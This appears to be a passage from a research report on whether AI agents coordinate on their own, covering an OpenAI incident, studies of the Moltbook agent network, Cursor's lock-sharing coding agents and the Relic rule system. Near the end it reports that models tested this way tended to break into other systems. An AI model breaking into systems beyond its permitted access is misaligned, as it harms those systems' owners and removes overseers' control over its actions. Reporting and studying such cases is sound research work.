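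The comparison describes the agents' behaviour well but does not identify its cause. Simon worked from published accounts and acknowledges that similar instructions, a shared environment or shared training could also explain why several agents invented the same conventions. The wiki shows that the July case was not unique. But both groups came from the same company and shared a training background, so they are not two independent tests of what AI agents do when left alone.

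### A social network without a shared task

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. Coalitions and institutions should have appeared there if contact between large numbers of agents were enough to produce them.

Early reports suggested that agents had organised themselves. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists studies in which agents proposed governments and economic systems and founded religions, including one called Crustafarianism. *Form Without Function* (2026) summarises research on more than 150,000 agents that formed communities around shared topics without human direction. It also cites a study of 39,026 posts, about 18% of which contained language urging readers to act. Toxic replies were rare, however, which the researchers took as a sign that the communities regulated themselves.

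A proposed government becomes an institution only when other agents follow it. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, therefore looked for lasting changes in how agents behaved and whom they listened to. By then, more than two million agents had registered.

To test whether agents learned from approval, Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into blocks of about ten and picked out the most and least popular posts in each block. If approval mattered, the agent's next block should have moved closer to the popular posts. It moved no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. They also compared what agents wrote before and after commenting on someone else's post. Commenting did not make the agents' later posts more similar to that post.

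No lasting leaders emerged. The few agents that attracted an unusual amount of attention each day differed from one day to the next. Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking for recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, five received comments that mentioned particular users or posts, and one received valid recommendations, which did not agree with one another.

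*MoltNet* (2026), which analysed the activity of 148,000 agents over a month, reaches a different conclusion. It reports that agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities, although they showed little emotional reciprocity and rarely engaged in real dialogue. Both studies can be right, because an agent might post more often after receiving votes, or copy a community's usual format, without changing the subjects it writes about. Local norms of style could also form without any agent becoming a leader or doing another a favour.

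The agents' owners may influence their behaviour more than other agents do. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier research in which an agent's behaviour depended mostly on its configuration file, the text that sets out its character, and hardly at all on social feedback. It is also uncertain how much of the activity came from AI. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that about 185,000 active agents showed patterns of activity like those in human communities, but notes a continuing debate about human presence on the site.

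Moltbook is a poor test of the original claim because its agents had no common task and did not save energy by cooperating. Digital tokens were the closest thing to an economic incentive. Li and colleagues saw schemes for creating tokens spread through thousands of posts, and concluded that coordination can arise quickly when interaction is tied directly to incentives. They report this only as an observation and did not measure it, and some owners may have told their agents to take part. Still, OpenAI's agents were far fewer but had problems that others could help them solve, and the contrast fits the view that contact alone does little to produce cooperation.

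### Coding agents that got in each other's way

A common goal is not enough for good coordination either. In early 2026, Cursor, a company that makes AI software for programmers, described what happened when it let coding agents of equal status organise their own work on a large project. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task at once.

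The agents held the locks for too long or forgot to release them, and even locks that worked properly caused queues. Twenty agents achieved only as much as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. An agent that keeps a lock loses nothing itself, but it blocks every other agent that needs the lock. This has the same effect as free riding, although forgetfulness is enough to explain it.

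Cursor had supplied the lock as part of the system, so the agents only had to use an existing rule well. OpenAI's agents had similar trouble with HOLD and VETO. It is much easier to agree on a signal for "leave this alone" than to make sure that everyone removes it when they have finished.

Coding agents can also block one another without a lock. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one agent changing how part of a program connects to the rest while another keeps building on the old version. In their tests, agents that coordinated as equals did worse as a result. Their remedy is a system in which agents review the team's work, propose rules and decide which to adopt. The software enforces these rules even after the agents that wrote them have left. In one case, repeated clashes led to a rule that agents must review changes to such connections.

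The system reversed the loss from coordination. As in SCARCE, the agents devised the rules, while the designers provided the means of adopting, recording and enforcing them. OpenAI's agents built their own conventions but had no comparable way to enforce them. Agents therefore seem able to identify what has gone wrong and suggest a sensible rule, but they benefit from help in enforcing it.

### Causes that observation cannot separate

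The OpenAI case shows that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without instructions, because investigators could trace the messages to the agents that wrote them. It cannot establish why they did so, because several possible causes were present in the same agents at the same time. Separating them would take experiments that change one cause while keeping the others fixed.

| Possible cause | What the OpenAI case offers | How researchers could test it |
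|---|---|---|
| Incentive to finish tasks | Most tasks discussed were ones that no model had solved | Give some agents only tasks they can solve alone |
| Incentive to save energy | No reported reward for saving tokens | Reward agents for tokens they leave unused |
| Training in teamwork | Improvised communication had already appeared in training | Compare models trained with and without teamwork |
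| Habits from human text | Agents spoke of fairness, promises and altruism | Change what a model learns about cooperation from text |

OpenAI's figures come closest to testing the first cause, because the agents did not choose how hard their tasks were. But an agent with an easy task finishes sooner and has less time to find the board, so a fair comparison would also need runs of equal length.

A model's behaviour can also depend heavily on the instructions and software around it. After the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into other systems during this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. In this comparison, OpenAI measured break-ins rather than cooperation.

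Repeating the July events with the original agents would be difficult. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the activity, and its own researchers can no longer access it.
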